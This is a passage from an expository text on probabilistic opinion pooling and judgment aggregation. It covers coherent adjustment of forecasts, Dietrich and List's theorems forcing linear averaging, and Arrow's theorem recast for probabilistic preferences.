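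The move improves the forecast whatever the truth turns out to be, because the truth is always one of the corners, and moving from outside a convex set to its nearest point brings one closer to every point in the set. Measured by the Brier score, here the sum of the squared differences from the truth, the correction reduces the error of the panel's average by about 0.18 if q is true and p is false, and by about 0.014 in each of the other three cases. Hess and Levine present a more general version, due to Predd and others, for every proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster can expect to minimize only by stating an honest probability, and each such rule has its own matching measure of distance.

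Predd and colleagues report that Osherson and Vardi's experiments found that correcting each judge separately made the judges more accurate, that replacing their forecasts with the panel's coherent aggregate also made them more accurate, and that the aggregate did better than the separate corrections. Under the Brier score, geometry guarantees the direction of the first two improvements for an exact solution, so we learn only their size from the experiments.

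In one data set, 47 business students at Rice University each estimated the chances of 34 events concerning stock prices in the third quarter of 2000. Predd and colleagues used a faster approximation of the method and found that the average Brier penalty fell from 0.309 for the raw forecasts to 0.286 with plain averaging, 0.273 after correcting each student separately, and 0.245 with the coherent aggregate. The aggregate also had the lowest penalty in their four other data sets, which covered economic indicators, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston.

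Results were more mixed on a second measure, for which there is no such guarantee. This measure is the average probability that forecasters gave to events that happened, minus the average for events that did not. Correcting individuals raised this difference in all five data sets. Aggregating the panel raised it further only for the stock forecasts. In the other four data sets, the difference was lower after aggregation than after individual correction. So the evidence for removing incoherence is better than the evidence for also merging the panel.

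Finding the nearest coherent assignment is also hard to compute. The general problem is NP-hard, because even checking coherence includes deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. Osherson and Vardi's search procedure took hours on panels of reasonable size. Predd and colleagues repaired small groups of related propositions in turn, such as a conjunction and its two parts, and repeated this until the numbers settled. This took about ten seconds for the 1,598 stock forecasts, though the result may still contain incoherence that can't be detected within any one small group. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a version of this method to nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election, with more weight for more credible judges. The weighting significantly improved accuracy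 over the unweighted versions.

The answer depends on choices that coherence does not settle, such as the order of the steps. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) compares three procedures: fixing each person's probabilities before aggregating, aggregating before fixing, and doing both at once. With squared differences and complete answers, the last two give the same result, shown in the bottom row of the table. Fixing Chris's row first changes it to (0.95, 0.30, 0.30), and the panel's average becomes 0.20 for q and 0.17 for "p and q".

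The measure of distance is also a choice. When several experts estimate the probability of the same event, squared differences lead to the ordinary average. Hess and Levine show that a common alternative, a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, leads to the average of the log odds.

Redundant questions can also change the result. Suppose Alice, Bob and Chris also gave a probability for "not q", each 1 minus their figure for q. This would tell the panel nothing new, but their opinions on q would count twice in the sum of squares, and the panel's value for q would drop from 0.18 to 0.16. Hess and Levine argue that such repetition should not affect a merging method's result, at least when each expert is coherent.

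The method also gives up independence. In the table, the panel's probability for q rises from 0.10 to 0.18 purely because of what the judges said about "p and q". But independence fails only when the stated numbers need repair, because if all the judges are coherent and answer every question, the nearest coherent assignment is their equal-weight average.

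## A climate panel: when averaging is the only rule left

A group that answers with probabilities can always stay coherent by averaging its members' probabilities, but other rules might work too. The number of rules that work depends on how the propositions are connected and on which agreements among the members a rule must respect. Dietrich and List worked out this dependence, using a panel of climate experts as their main example.

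### The panel and its "if"

The panel judges three propositions and their negations:

- A: atmospheric CO2 is above a certain threshold.
- If A then B: there is a mechanism by which CO2 above that threshold makes Arctic summers ice-free.
- B: Arctic summers are ice-free.

In this order, the only impossible row of the eight is (1,1,0), in which CO2 is above the threshold and the mechanism exists, but the ice remains.

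The panel's "if" describes a mechanism, which may be absent even if CO2 stays low. It is not the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. With a material conditional, an expert who gave A a probability of 0.1 would have to give the conditional at least 0.9, whatever she thought about ice. A material conditional would also exclude (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (1,0,1), and Dietrich and List say that excluding them would make little sense here. Their earlier paper, *The aggregation of propositional attitudes* (2010), used a material conditional for a similar panel on emissions and the Greenland ice.

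An assignment is coherent on this agenda exactly when P(B) is at least P(A) + P(if A then B) − 1. The coherent assignments form a cube with one corner sliced off. They fill five sixths of the full cube, while the court's tetrahedron fills only one sixth, so the panel has a wider range of unusual rules available.

| | A | if A then B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expert 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
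| Expert 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Extremes rule | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Cubic rule | 0.608 | 0.504 | 0.500 |

The median fails, because its first two figures require at least 0.6 for B. The last two rules never fail.

The extremes rule takes the lowest probability that any expert gives to A, the lowest for the conditional, and the highest for B. Each expert's figure for B is at least the sum of her other two figures minus 1. The group's figures satisfy the same bound, because the rule can only lower the first two and raise the third. The rule is anonymous and independent, and it preserves consensus, but it is not systematic. It resembles the court's unanimity rule, which also made some propositions harder to establish than their negations.

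The cubic rule is systematic as well. It takes the equal-weight average x for each proposition and replaces it with

f(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³,

a function that Dietrich and List use in one of their proofs. It leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 unchanged and pulls everything else towards 1/2. It also treats negations correctly, since f(1 − x) = 1 − f(x).

To see that the result is coherent, let the averages for A, the conditional and "not B" be 1/2 + u, 1/2 + v and 1/2 + w. At most two of these three propositions can be true together, so the averages add up to at most 2, and u + v + w is at most 1/2. The new figures add up to at most 2 if u³ + v³ + w³ is at most 1/8. Raising u, v or w raises the sum of cubes, so we only need to check the case u + v + w = 1/2. There the sum of cubes equals 1/8 − 3(u + v)(v + w)(w + u). The first bracket is not negative, because u + v = 1/2 − w and w is at most 1/2. The same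 holds for the other two brackets, so the sum of cubes is at most 1/8.

So on this agenda, averaging is not the only rule that satisfies anonymity, systematicity and consensus preservation. To rule out the others, we need either a richer agenda or a requirement that the rule preserve more kinds of agreement.

### The older theorems needed a very rich agenda

The classical results took the first route by assuming that the agenda is an algebra, which is closed under "not", "and" and "or". Most authors required a σ-algebra, which is also closed under joining infinite sequences of propositions with "or". János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980 and K. J. McConway in 1981 proved that on a σ-algebra with more than four propositions, every rule that satisfies independence and consensus preservation is linear. McConway also showed, as did Wagner in 1982, that a rule on such a σ-algebra is systematic if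 and only if it is linear.

Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, state the result for a list of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as which horse will win a race. With three or more horses, independence and consensus preservation force the group's probabilities to be weighted averages with the same weights for every horse. With two horses, many non-linear rules also meet both conditions. The cubic rule turns averages of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.532 and 0.468, which add up to 1. With three horses and averages of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it gives 0.5, 0.4375 and 0.4375, which add up to 1.375.

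Few real panels have an agenda that is an algebra. The climate panel's agenda has six propositions, but there are seven possible rows, so closing it under "and" and "or" would produce 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 propositions. For *k* logically independent propositions, Dietrich and List put the number at 2 to the power 2<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 16 for two propositions and 65,536 for four. Most of these compounds interest nobody, and some are hard to assess. For example, to give a probability to "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", one needs a view on each event and on how the two are related.

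Independence is also harder to defend for such compounds. It would be odd to settle the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" without considering what the members think about each part. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List therefore keep the rich agenda but require independence only for some basic propositions, the premises. A rich agenda is more natural when the experts estimate a quantity. A market analyst who describes next month's share price by a log-normal distribution has to choose only two parameters to give every range of prices a probability.

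### Agreements that the numbers leave open

For agendas that are not algebras, Dietrich and List strengthen consensus preservation instead. They distinguish three kinds of belief. An expert's explicitly revealed beliefs are the probabilities she states. Her implicitly revealed beliefs concern propositions outside the agenda whose probabilities follow from those she states. If she is certain of A, for example, she must also be certain of "A or B". Her unrevealed beliefs are those that her stated probabilities do not determine. If she gives both A and B a probability of 0.5, she may be certain that they are either both true or both false, or she may think them unrelated.

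*Consensus compatibility* protects possible agreement of this last kind. It applies to any proposition that can be built from the agenda with "not", "and" and "or". If each member's stated probabilities are compatible with being certain of the proposition, the group's probabilities must be too, even though the members may not in fact be certain of it. Dietrich and List defend the condition as a precaution, since the group should not rule out something that its members might all privately be certain of.

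*Conditional consensus compatibility* is weaker. It concerns only what members could be certain of given something else, such as a famine given a civil war. Dietrich and List show that it is equivalent to preserving possible implications. If each member's probabilities are compatible with being certain of a whole finite list of implications between propositions on the agenda, the group's probabilities must be too.

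Consensus compatibility implies the conditional version, which implies ordinary consensus preservation. When the agenda is an algebra, the three are equivalent, because every compound event is on the agenda and so no such beliefs stay unrevealed.

Both of the climate panel's unusual rules violate the conditional version. Suppose one expert gives 0.4 to both A and B, and another gives 0.6 to both. Each could be certain that A and B are either both true or both false. The extremes rule gives A 0.4 and B 0.6, so the group must give a probability of at least 0.2 to B being true and A false.

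Suppose every expert gives a probability of 1/3 to each of "not A", "not (if A then B)" and B. At least one of these must be true, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the experts could be certain that no two are true together. The cubic rule assigns each a probability of about 0.48, for a total of 1.44, so the group must give some probability to two or more being true together.

### Three theorems

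The theorems use two more terms for agendas. An agenda is *nested* if it consists of a chain of propositions, each entailing the next, and their negations. "The sea rises by more than a metre" and "the sea rises by more than half a metre" form such a chain. All other agendas are *non-nested*. An agenda is *partitional* if it contains three or more propositions, each of them possible, of which exactly one must be true, such as the propositions naming each horse in the race as the winner.

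Dietrich and List's definition of a pooling rule includes universal domain and coherent results. Every pooling rule that satisfies independence is linear under any of the following combinations of conditions.

| Theorem | Agenda | Consensus condition | Covers the climate panel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | non-nested, with more than four contingent propositions | consensus compatibility | yes |
| 5 | non-simple, with more than four contingent propositions | conditional consensus compatibility | yes |
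| 6 | path-connected and partitional | consensus preservation | no |

The weaker the consensus condition, the more tightly connected the agenda has to be. Each theorem has at least a partial converse. For any agenda with contingent propositions, a non-linear rule satisfies the conditions of Theorem 4 if the agenda is outside that theorem's class, and those of Theorem 5 if the agenda is finite and simple. The converse of Theorem 6 covers only finite agendas that are not path-connected. Theorem 5's size requirement is met automatically. A minimal inconsistent set of three propositions never contains a proposition together with its negation, so the agenda has at least six contingent propositions. Gordienko and colleagues restate Theorem 4 for sentences of propositional logic instead of sets of possible worlds.

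The climate agenda is non-simple, because A, "if A then B" and "not B" form a minimal inconsistent set, but it is not path-connected. Apart from trivial steps from a proposition to itself, every conditional entailment comes from that set and leads from one of its three members to the negation of another. For example, A entails B given the conditional. No chain of entailments leads from these negations back to the members, so none connects B to "not B". Because the agenda is not path-connected, the extremes rule and the cubic rule can satisfy independence and consensus preservation. If the panel must also respect possible implications, only weighted averages are left.

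### Why only averages remain

The climate panel can illustrate the three steps in the proof of Theorem 5. By independence, the group's probability for A is some function D<sub>A</sub> of the members' probabilities for A, and likewise for every other proposition.

The first step shows that all these functions are the same. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be any list of probabilities. Suppose member i gives probability xᵢ to the case where A and B are both true, and 1 − xᵢ to the case where both are false. Every member can then be certain that A and B are either both true or both false, so the group's probabilities must be compatible with that certainty too. This requires the group to give A and B the same probability, so D<sub>A</sub>(x) = D<sub>B</sub>(x).

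The argument works for any two propositions that can both be true and can both be false. A and "not A" always have opposite truth values, but "not (if A then B)" links them. It can be true when A is true and false when A is false, and the same holds for "not A", because the mechanism may be present or absent whether CO2 is high or low. A single function D therefore covers the whole agenda. Dietrich and List prove that such links connect all the contingent propositions on every non-nested agenda. On a nested agenda, the links never connect the propositions in the chain to their negations.

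With only ordinary consensus preservation, this step gives a weaker result. Suppose A conditionally entails B and everyone is certain of the helping propositions. The group must then be certain of them too, so it can't give A a higher probability than B. Hence D<sub>A</sub> is at most D<sub>B</sub>, and the extremes rule satisfies this inequality without making the two functions equal. Equality requires a path back from B to A, which path-connectedness provides in Theorem 6. The argument matches the one by which power over one proposition spread to others in the voting case.

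The second step shows that D(x) + D(y) + D(z) = 1 whenever every member's three numbers xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ add up to 1. On the climate agenda, three of the possible rows make exactly one member of the minimal inconsistent set false:

| Row | Only false member of the set | Probability from member i |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | A | xᵢ |
| (1,0,0) | if A then B | yᵢ |
| (1,1,1) | not B | zᵢ |

If member i spreads her probability over these rows as shown, she gives xᵢ to "not A", yᵢ to "not (if A then B)" and zᵢ to B. Logic requires at least one of these three to be true. Every member is also certain that no two are true together, which amounts to a set of implications, such as "not A" implies "not B". The group's numbers must therefore be consistent with certainty that exactly one of the three is true, so they must add up to 1. The cubic rule passes the first step but fails this one.

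What remains is algebra. Write **0** and **1** for the lists in which every member gives 0 or every member gives 1. Consensus preservation gives D(**0**) = 0. Setting z = **0** in the equation gives D(x) + D(**1** − x) = 1. Now take any two lists x and y whose sum x + y contains no number above 1. The equation gives

D(x) + D(y) + D(**1** − x − y) = 1,

and we also know that D(x + y) + D(**1** − x − y) = 1. Subtracting one from the other leaves

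D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).

This is a version of Cauchy's functional equation. It lets us split a list into one part per member, (x₁, 0, …, 0), (0, x₂, 0, …, 0) and so on, and add up the results. Each member's contribution depends only on her own number, and multiplying that number by a fraction multiplies the contribution by the same fraction. If member i contributes wᵢ when her number is 1, she contributes 2wᵢ/3 when it is 2/3. Contributions are never negative, so raising a member's number never lowers her contribution, and member i must therefore contribute wᵢxᵢ even when xᵢ is irrational. The weights add up to 1, because the group assigns probability 1 when every member does.

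Theorems 4 and 6 differ mainly in how they reach the equation for three lists. Under Theorem 6, a partitional agenda supplies three mutually exclusive propositions. The members assign probability zero to any others in the partition, and consensus preservation makes the group do the same. Under Theorem 4, the agenda always contains three propositions that remain consistent when any one of them is negated. The members can then be certain that exactly one of the three is false, and consensus compatibility extends this possible certainty to the group.

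The conditions refer only to certainty, but the result applies to every degree of belief. For example, if all the experts give A a probability of 0.7, their weighted average is also 0.7, even though no condition requires this directly.

The weights also have to be the same for every proposition, so the panel cannot defer to a different specialist on each one. Suppose expert 1 knows most about CO2, expert 2 about the mechanism and expert 3 about sea ice. Taking each proposition's probability from the relevant specialist gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. These are incoherent, because the first two require a probability of at least 0.6 for B. The theorems do not determine what the common weights should be. Lehrer had proposed that the members repeatedly assess one another's expertise until they all accept the same weights.

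### Thresholds on a single scale

More alternatives to averaging are available on a nested agenda. Let A now mean that the Arctic will have an ice-free summer by 2040, and B that it will have one by 2060. A entails B, so coherence requires only that A be no more probable than B.

If the panel's averages are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, squaring them gives 0.36 and 0.64. A still has a lower probability than B, so the result is coherent, and it leaves a probability of 0.28 for a first ice-free summer between the two dates. The group then gives "not A" 0.64 and "not B" 0.36. Any linear rule squared like this satisfies independence and even consensus compatibility. Dietrich and List use it as their example of a rule that is neither linear nor systematic. It applies the same formula to A and B but a different one to their negations.

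The median is a better reason to care about nested agendas than a rule that turns a unanimous 0.6 into 0.36, which a panel would hardly want. If every expert finds A no more probable than B, the median for A is no higher than the median for B. An odd-sized panel can therefore use medians for thresholds on one scale, which protects the result against a single extreme opinion.

This stops working if the panel also judges the interval between the thresholds.

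| | By 2040 | After 2040 but by 2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Expert 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Expert 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The medians add up to 1.1. If the same experts, with the same opinions about the ice, had judged only the two thresholds, the panel would have reported 0.3 by 2040 and 0.6 by 2060. The second agenda, which includes both thresholds and the interval, is partitional and contains every contingent compound of the three periods, so the classical theorem applies.

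### Propositions with nothing in common

Theorem 4 also covers agendas without any logical connections, if they contain at least three propositions and their negations. A panel might judge whether global warming will continue, whether interest rates will stay low and whether there will be a blizzard. Any three numbers from 0 to 1 are coherent here, so independence and ordinary consensus preservation allow almost any rule, including taking the median. With consensus compatibility, averaging is still the only option.

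The reason is that it protects connections the members might believe in. Suppose three experts give three propositions the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Each expert's probabilities add up to 1, so all three experts could be certain that exactly one of the propositions is true. The median for each proposition is 0.3. The medians add up to only 0.9, so a group that adopts them must allow a chance of at least 0.1 that none is true. The averages are 1/3 each and add up to 1, so the group can still be certain that exactly one is true.

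The conditional version is too weak to exclude every other rule here. One such rule reports 1 when the average is above 1/2, 0 when it is below, and 1/2 when it equals 1/2. On unrelated propositions, this rule preserves every possible set of implications between single propositions. It therefore preserves "at most one of the three is true", but not "at least one is true". In the example it returns (0,0,0), so the group is certain that none of the propositions is true.

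With only two unrelated propositions, the same rounding rule satisfies even full consensus compatibility, because implications can then express everything a person might be certain of. Theorem 4 therefore requires more than four contingent propositions, since two propositions and their negations make exactly four.

The importance of these results depends on how convincing the strong conditions are. Dietrich and List find them less compelling than ordinary consensus preservation, though defensible in some cases. An expert's probabilities for three unrelated events might happen to add up to 1, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but she almost certainly does not think that exactly one of the events will happen. For unrelated propositions, the case for averaging therefore rests on protecting an agreement that probably does not exist. The worry is smaller for the climate agenda, since experts might well think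 that high CO2 and ice-free summers go together. A panel that cares about such an agreement can also add the compound proposition to the agenda and ask its members about it, and ordinary consensus preservation then protects the agreement.

### The same conditions applied to votes

Dietrich and List combine their three theorems with earlier results on yes/no judgments, including one Dietrich published in 2016. The unified versions, which they call 4+, 5+ and 6+, have the same agendas and conditions as in the table of theorems, but the judgments may be either probabilities or yes/no answers. Every rule that meets the conditions is linear, and therefore a dictatorship if the judgments are yes/no. In the yes/no case of 6+, even-number negatability can replace the stronger requirement that the agenda be partitional.

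The court's original agenda shows what 5+ adds to the Arrow-type theorem. Like the climate agenda, it is non-simple but not path-connected, which is why the court could use the unanimity rule. Conditional consensus compatibility also excludes that rule. The judges who voted (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) all accept that if p is false, q is true, but the unanimity rule returns (0,0,0), which makes both false. The stronger condition requires the court to respect their agreement on "p or q" even when it isn't put to a vote. Dictatorships are then the only rules left for votes, but any weighted average can still be used for probabilities.

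Majority voting on three unrelated propositions has the same problem. It is always consistent, and it satisfies independence and ordinary consensus preservation. But if each of three voters accepts a different proposition and rejects the other two, all of them are committed to the view that at least one is true, while the majority rejects all three. By 4+, consensus compatibility again leaves only dictatorships. The condition is easier to defend for votes than for probabilities, because a complete set of yes/no answers settles every compound proposition, so the voters really do share the view that the majority overrides.

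In *Algebraic aggregation theory* (1986), Ariel Rubinstein and Peter Fishburn had looked for a common source of the two results. They treat opinions as rows of numbers from any field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They require independence and that the group adopt any value on which all members agree. If the permitted rows are all the solutions of one linear equation with at least three terms, any rule that meets these conditions must be additive, as in Cauchy's equation. For real numbers, an additive rule that is also continuous or monotone is a weighted sum with weights adding up to 1.

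Their framework also explains the odd-number rule for p, q and "p if and only if q". In the field that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, the consistent rows on that agenda are the solutions of x + y + z = 1. The odd-number rule adds the three judges' rows in this arithmetic, so it is the counterpart of averaging. The rule failed on the court's agenda because such sums can be inconsistent there. Rubinstein and Fishburn prove that, over a finite field, every linear rule that meets their conditions is dictatorial unless the permitted rows form a linear subspace or a shifted copy of one.

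A later attempt at unification works less well for probabilities. *Universal algebra for general aggregation theory* (Herzberg 2015) derives both the dictatorship theorem and a version of McConway's theorem from the claim that acceptable rules preserve a certain algebraic structure. In that structure, the value of a "strong or" is the sum of the two parts' values, capped at 1. Ordinary averages do not preserve this structure. If two members give a proposition the values 1 and 0, their average is 1/2. Joining the proposition to itself with the strong "or" leaves the members' values unchanged, so the average is still 1/2. The structure, however, requires 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Applied literally, the condition leaves only dictatorships even when the group answers with numbers, so it can't be the source of McConway's result.

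### What could replace partitionality?

Theorem 6 is the only one of the three that needs no more than ordinary consensus preservation, but its agenda condition is stronger than necessary. For the court that also rules on costs, averaging is the only option even though no three propositions on the agenda divide up all the possibilities. When "p or q" is true, exactly one of "p and q", "not p" and "not q" is true, so the proof works as before if every judge is certain of "p or q". Dietrich and List mention a broader definition of partitionality that covers such cases. It requires a three-way division only among the possibilities that remain once certain propositions on the agenda are true. Independence and consensus preservation therefore allow every weighted average of probabilities on this agenda, and no other rule, whereas under voting they allowed only dictatorships.

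Path-connectedness alone is not enough. Dietrich and List's counterexample has four possibilities, and its agenda contains every proposition that is true in exactly two of them, which is again the agenda of p, q and "p if and only if q". The uncertain judges from the court had averages of 0.7 for p, 0.6 for q and 0.4 for both, so the biconditional has a probability of 0.5. The cubic rule turns these into 0.532 for p, 0.504 for q and 0.5 for the biconditional. These figures are coherent, with probabilities of 0.268 for both, 0.264 for p alone, 0.236 for q alone and 0.232 for neither. Dietrich and List prove that the rule gives coherent probabilities for every profile.

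This agenda, which lacks even-number negatability, is also the standard exception in the voting case, so they suggested that even-number negatability might be the right replacement for partitionality. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* later found that path-connectedness and even-number negatability are exactly the right agenda conditions for a related problem, in which members state probabilities and the group forms yes/no beliefs that may be incomplete.

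For probabilities, however, even-number negatability is not enough. Suppose a firm will appoint at least one but not all of three candidates, and a panel judges whether each one will be appointed. The agenda is path-connected because if the first two candidates are appointed, the third is not, and if neither of the first two is appointed, the third is. It is also even-number-negatable because "all three are appointed" is impossible, but negating any two of its three parts gives a possible outcome.

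The three probabilities are coherent exactly when they add up to between 1 and 2, since their sum is the expected number of appointments. The cubic rule keeps the sum within these limits. The calculation for the climate panel shows that the sum is at most 2, and the same calculation for the negations shows that it is at least 1. The rule is also systematic and preserves consensus, but it turns a unanimous 0.7 into 0.532, so it is not linear. Rankings of three options have the same logical structure.

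The exact agenda condition therefore remains an open question. The broader version of partitionality fits all these examples. It holds for the court that rules on costs and fails on both agendas where the cubic rule is allowed. Dietrich and List did not know whether it is the weakest condition that works, and no later paper appears to have settled this.

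## Ranking three options: Arrow's theorem with probabilities

Kenneth Arrow published his theorem in 1951, half a century before the theory of yes/no judgments. It concerns groups that have to rank three or more options, such as candidates, policies or restaurants. A ranking is a set of yes/no judgments, so we can ask what happens to the theorem when the group may answer with probabilities.

### From a ranking to a row of judgments

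Suppose a panel ranks three options x, y and z, without ties. The *preference agenda* contains the proposition "a is above b" for every two different options a and b. Because there are no ties, the negation of "x is above y" is "y is above x", so the agenda contains the negation of each of its propositions.

For three options, we can write a ranking as a row of answers to "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x". Transitivity connects these answers logically. If x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z, so the row (1,1,1) is inconsistent. The row (0,0,0) is also inconsistent, because it puts z above y, y above x and x above z. The other six rows are the six possible rankings.

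Translating judgments into preferences is harder, as List and Pettit found when they compared their theorem with Arrow's. One could treat each consistent judgment set as an option, but a judge's votes would then show only her favourite option, not how she ranks the others.

### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority judgments about rankings can contradict one another. In the table, "xyz" means that x is best and z is worst.

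| | x above y | y above z | z above x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (xyz) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 (yzx) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 (zxy) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The majority's answers form a cycle, but the averages are coherent because they are the probabilities that result from assigning 1/3 to each of the three voters' rankings.

Every ranking makes one or two of the three propositions true, so their probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. Here they add up to 2, the maximum. The group is therefore certain, as every voter is, that two of the propositions are true, but it has no view about which two.

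For three options, coherence requires only these two limits. With more options, the limits apply to every three of them. According to *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2025), meeting these limits guarantees coherence for up to five options but not for more. The paper describes finding a minimal list of inequalities for more than six options as an open problem, but averaging doesn't require such a list.

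### Arrow's theorem on this agenda

For rankings without ties, Arrow's theorem takes the following form:

With three or more options, every aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, independence and consensus preservation and always returns a ranking is a dictatorship.

In Arrow's terms, independence applied to pairs of options is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and consensus preservation is the *weak Pareto principle*. His version of the theorem allows ties, so the dictator decides only the comparisons on which she has a strict preference.

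The theorem follows from the Arrow-type theorem for judgments because the preference agenda is path-connected. Three conditional entailments lead from "x above y" to its own negation:

- "x above y" entails "x above z", given "y above z".
- "x above z" entails "y above z", given "y above x".
- "y above z" entails "y above x", given "z above x".

A coalition that can put x above y can therefore also put y above x, which rules out anything like the court's unanimity rule here. The agenda is also even-number-negatable, because reversing the first two comparisons in the cycle gives the ranking zyx.

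### The same conditions for probabilities

Dietrich and List apply their theorem for non-simple agendas to the case where members state how probable they find each comparison. They conclude that, with more than two options, every pooling rule that satisfies independence and conditional consensus compatibility is linear. Conversely, every linear rule satisfies both conditions. With only two options, some non-linear rules do too.

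| Arrow's condition | Counterpart for probabilities | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The rule accepts every combination of rankings | It accepts every combination of coherent assignments | Stronger, since a ranking is an assignment of 0s and 1s |
| The result is a ranking | The result is a coherent assignment | Weaker |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Independence | The same, applied to probabilities |
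| Weak Pareto principle | Conditional consensus compatibility | Stronger; the exact counterpart is consensus preservation |

As with the court, only the requirement on the result has become weaker.

Dietrich and List needed the stronger consensus condition because the preference agenda is never partitional. Two comparisons exclude each other only if they are opposites, so no three can divide up the possibilities. Ordinary consensus preservation also allows the cubic rule from the climate panel when there are three options. In Condorcet's cycle, that rule changes each average from 2/3 to about 0.52, for a total of 1.56. The group then assigns a probability of 0.44 to the case where only one of the three comparisons is true, although every voter accepts two of them. All three voters accept, for example, that if y is above x, then y is also above z. The stronger condition, conditional consensus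 compatibility, preserves such agreements and so excludes the cubic rule.

### With six options, Arrow's own conditions are enough

The cubic rule keeps the total for every three options between 1 and 2, so it stays coherent for up to five options. It fails with six. Suppose three voters rank the options a to f as follows.

| | Ranking | d above a | e above b | f above c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | b c d a e f | 1 | 0 | 0 |
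| Voter 2 | a c e b d f | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | a b f c d e | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cubic rule | | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

All three voters put a above e and f, b above d and f, and c above d and e. Given these agreements, no two of the comparisons in the table can be true together. For instance, if d were above a and e above b, then d would be above itself, because a is above e and b is above d. The three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 1, but under the cubic rule they add up to 1.44.

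The example leads to a general result. Path-connectedness, independence and consensus preservation imply that the group uses a single function D for all comparisons. Suppose each member i divides her probability among the three rankings in the table, giving them xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ. The group must respect the unanimous comparisons, so D(x) + D(y) + D(z) is at most 1. With three options, members can instead divide the same probabilities among the rankings that make only one proposition in the cycle true. At least one of those propositions must be true, so the sum is also at least 1. The sum therefore equals 1, and the climate panel's proof derived weighted averages from this equation.

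With six or more options, the exact counterparts of Arrow's conditions allow only weighted averages. The stronger consensus condition matters only for three, four or five options. The example also bears on the open question about partitionality, because it shows that the broader condition is not the weakest that works. The six-option agenda is not partitional even in the broader sense, since whenever some comparisons make three others mutually exclusive, all three can still be false.

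The number six already appears in research on *randomised social orderings*, where members submit ordinary rankings and the group's answer is a lottery over rankings. Salvador Barberà and Hugo Sonnenschein studied such rules in 1978, using counterparts of Arrow's conditions. Under these rules, a coalition's power is the probability that the group ranks x above y when exactly that coalition's members do. According to Pattanaik and Barrett's *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, the early results showed only that this power is subadditive, meaning that when two coalitions with no shared members combine, their joint power is at most the sum of their separate powers. Andrew McLennan proved in 1980 that with at least six options it is additive, so a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers.

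With three voters and three options, the cubic rule gives one voter a power of 0.48 and two together only 0.52, whereas equal-weight averaging gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Additive power gives the same probabilities for pairs of options as drawing a voter at random and adopting her ranking. The same lottery underlies the averages for the court.

### What the numbers could mean

Dietrich and List offer two readings of a member's probability for "x above y". On the *belief* reading, it is her degree of confidence that x is above y in the correct ranking, which makes sense only if a correct ranking exists. One exists when engineers rank three bridge designs by how much weight each can bear, but there may be none when friends choose a restaurant by taste.

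On the *vague-preference* reading, the number is the degree to which she prefers x to y. Dietrich and List's framework requires these degrees to be coherent, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z to degree 0.9 each must prefer x to z to at least degree 0.8. Probability theory explains why degrees of belief should obey this rule, but it is less clear why degrees of preference should.

They do obey it when a person weighs several criteria, each of which ranks all the options. Suppose a buyer compares three bicycles by price, comfort and speed, and gives each criterion a weight. If her degree of preference for one bicycle over another is the total weight of the criteria on which it ranks higher, her degrees are a weighted average of complete rankings and are therefore coherent. With equal weights, the three criteria could even produce Condorcet's cycle within one person, with a degree of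 2/3 for each comparison.

Other vague preferences do not fit this pattern. Barrett and Salles, in *Social Choice with Fuzzy Preferences*, describe a listener who likes the Berg Quartet's version of Beethoven's *Grosse Fuge* for its energy and the Juilliard Quartet's for its poetry. The degrees of these two preferences need not add up to 1. They also quote the logician Alasdair Urquhart's objection that attaching exact numbers to vague statements is highly artificial. Some theorists therefore use ordered grades such as "a little" and "much", but averaging these grades requires turning them into numbers first.

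### Why fuzzy preferences brought dictators back

Beginning in the 1970s, economists tried to escape Arrow's theorem with *fuzzy preferences*, which are degrees of preference between 0 and 1, but many of their results were also impossibility theorems. Dietrich and List attribute this to the usual conditions on fuzzy preferences, which do not require coherence. They are correct, but a more exact explanation is that the conditions that replaced coherence often exclude averages.

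A common one is *max-min transitivity*, which says that the degree for "x above z" must be at least the smaller of the degrees for "x above y" and "y above z". The averages in Condorcet's cycle violate it, because "x above y" and "y above z" both get 2/3 but "x above z" gets only 1/3. Barrett and Salles report that, for one standard way of defining strict preference, this condition leads to a kind of dictator when combined with counterparts of Arrow's conditions and a requirement that the group respond to added support. Whenever this person strictly prefers x to y to any degree, so does the group.

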